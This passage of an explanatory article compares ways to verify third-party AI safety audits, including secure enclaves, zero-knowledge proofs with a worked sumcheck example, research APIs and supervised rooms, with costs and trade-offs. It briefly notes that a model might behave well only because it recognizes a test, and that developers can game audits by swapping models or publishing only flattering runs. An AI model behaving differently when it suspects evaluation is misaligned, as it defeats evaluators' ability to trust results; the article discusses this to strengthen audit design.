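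Compressed models are another difficulty. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that an audit of one could support claims about the other. This is risky because the two versions may perform differently. In their experiments, a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test in the enclave, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9 percent on an ordinary server. Differences in the setup may explain part of the gap, but a customer using one version shouldn't assume that the other's score applies.

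Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive because the Amazon enclaves they used had no graphics processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar hardware without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave itself multiplied the cost by 2.2, and the whole system cost about 48 times as much as ordinary service on a graphics processor. They expected that graphics processors with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

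Some companies already serve customers from attested hardware. Noze describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a server its credentials only after comparing its software with "internal reference values". This check protects Google against tampering, but a customer who wants independent proof needs to know which values are correct and what software they represent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

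With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test on its own computers and proves that the result came from a particular set of weights, without showing the weights. This doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights similar to the root hash in CoIn's billing check. After that, the developer can't change the weights without detection.

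Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that many systems check these sums using a method called sumcheck. For example, let f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four possible values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, and the developer claims that they add up to 11.

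1. The developer adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives 5x + 3. The auditor puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The auditor picks a random number for x, say 4, for which 5x + 3 is 23. The developer replies with f(4, y) = 7y + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23 as they should.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 5, for which 7y + 8 is 43. The auditor then checks that f(4, 5) really is 43, using the commitment.

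A developer that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would give the wrong value for almost any x the auditor might pick. The developer would have to keep lying until the last step, where a check against the commitment would almost certainly expose the lie. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Real systems also mask the formulas so they reveal nothing about the weights.

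*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit built around such proofs. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test, so it can't adjust the model to suit the questions. But it then sees the questions and can train its next model on them, so the auditor needs a new test each time. The proof also concerns a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, which may not behave exactly like the version on sale.

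Producing proofs takes far longer than running the model because the developer has to account for every intermediate number, often using arithmetic on integers of about 256 bits. Xia and colleagues collected the reported performance figures but warn against comparing the systems directly, since the hardware and settings differ.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
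| DeepProve | 270 million parameters | A whole generated answer | 86 tokens a minute |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Attestable | 31 billion | A generated answer | 53 tokens a second |

Liang and colleagues' figure covers only the operations they measured, so a complete proof would take longer. Even at that speed, a test with 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens would take about 36 hours on one processor. Checking a proof, however, took them less than half a second.

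The figure from Attestable, a start-up unrelated to Schnabl and colleagues' paper, would be a large advance. It applies to Google's open model Gemma 4 with up to 16,000 tokens of text. Noze notes that the company hasn't named its proof system or explained its security analysis. An auditor would need both before relying on the proofs, however fast they are, because a dishonest developer might be able to forge them.

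Memory can limit these proofs before time does. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model took about 45 gigabytes of memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte processor. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer, so many machines can work at once. The verifier also checks that the commitment matches the model the provider announced. But noze reports that NanoZK's complete measurements stop at a width of 128, while large models have widths in the thousands.

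Proofs could also show that customers get the audited model, if the developer proved each answer against the same commitment used in the audit. Proving every answer would be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove. This assumes a separate proof for each token, though, and newer systems prove the finished answer as a whole.

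Spot checks would be more practical. The developer would have to commit to every answer when sending it, and customers would later choose which ones it had to prove. If a developer used a cheaper model for one answer in ten, 44 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching it. The checks would take about ten hours at 803 seconds each.

A faster method gives up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while the paper's own method committed to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds. The provider then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. One check reveals very little of the model, but a provider that allowed thousands of checks on different paths could reveal a lot of it.

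### Research that nobody can plan in advance

Enclaves and proofs work best when both sides know in advance exactly what the test will be. In much safety research, evaluators choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. An evaluator may notice a strange answer, look at the activations behind it, suspect that the model recognizes the test, and then fine-tune the model to find out. In an enclave, both sides have to approve the code before each new step. If approval takes one day, an investigation with 30 steps takes 30 working days, and evaluators have sometimes had less than a week. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone has to translate each new calculation into equations.

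A research API is faster when the evaluator needs only approved operations. A supervised room offers the most freedom because the evaluator can change the experiment on the spot. Someone who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 similarly concluded in Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* that this work had needed evaluation teams "inside and alongside the frontier labs".

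Evaluators can combine the methods. A team could explore an early version of the model in a supervised room, using questions the team is willing to reveal. Once the team knows what to look for, it could write a fixed test with secret questions and run it on the final version in an enclave. The developer would know roughly what the test covered but couldn't train on the questions.

### A genuine result from a poor test

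Even proof that a model scored 94 on a test doesn't show that the model is safe. The test may have left out the most dangerous requests, or the grader may have missed subtle harm. If the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, an enclave will still certify the result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with this.

Keeping the test questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from publishing only its most flattering result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. A public log like the one in Schnabl and colleagues' system could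 expose this, but only if the rules require it to include every run, even the failures.

### Which method suits which conflict

Evaluators and developers should choose a method according to what each of them is trying to protect:

| Conflict | Most suitable method | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator needs activations or gradients, and the developer fears copying | Research API with a cap on output | The developer sees the test and could swap the model |
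| The evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for | Supervised room | The developer can watch, and ideas can leave in people's heads |
| The developer must not see the test questions | Secure enclave | Both sides have to trust the hardware and any code they can't inspect |
| Customers want proof that they get the audited model | Enclaves that check the hash of the weights | Filters and hidden instructions need checking too |
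| The two sides can't agree on hardware to trust | Zero-knowledge proof | It is slow, and the developer usually sees the test |
| The developer fears an unfavorable result | None | The developer can refuse to take part |

Enclaves are already practical for running a fixed safety test on a model that fits on one processor. The August pilot would have been more convincing with an independent cloud provider. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to occasional checks on smaller models. All of these methods can remove fear of theft as a reason to refuse an audit, but they still need the developer's cooperation.
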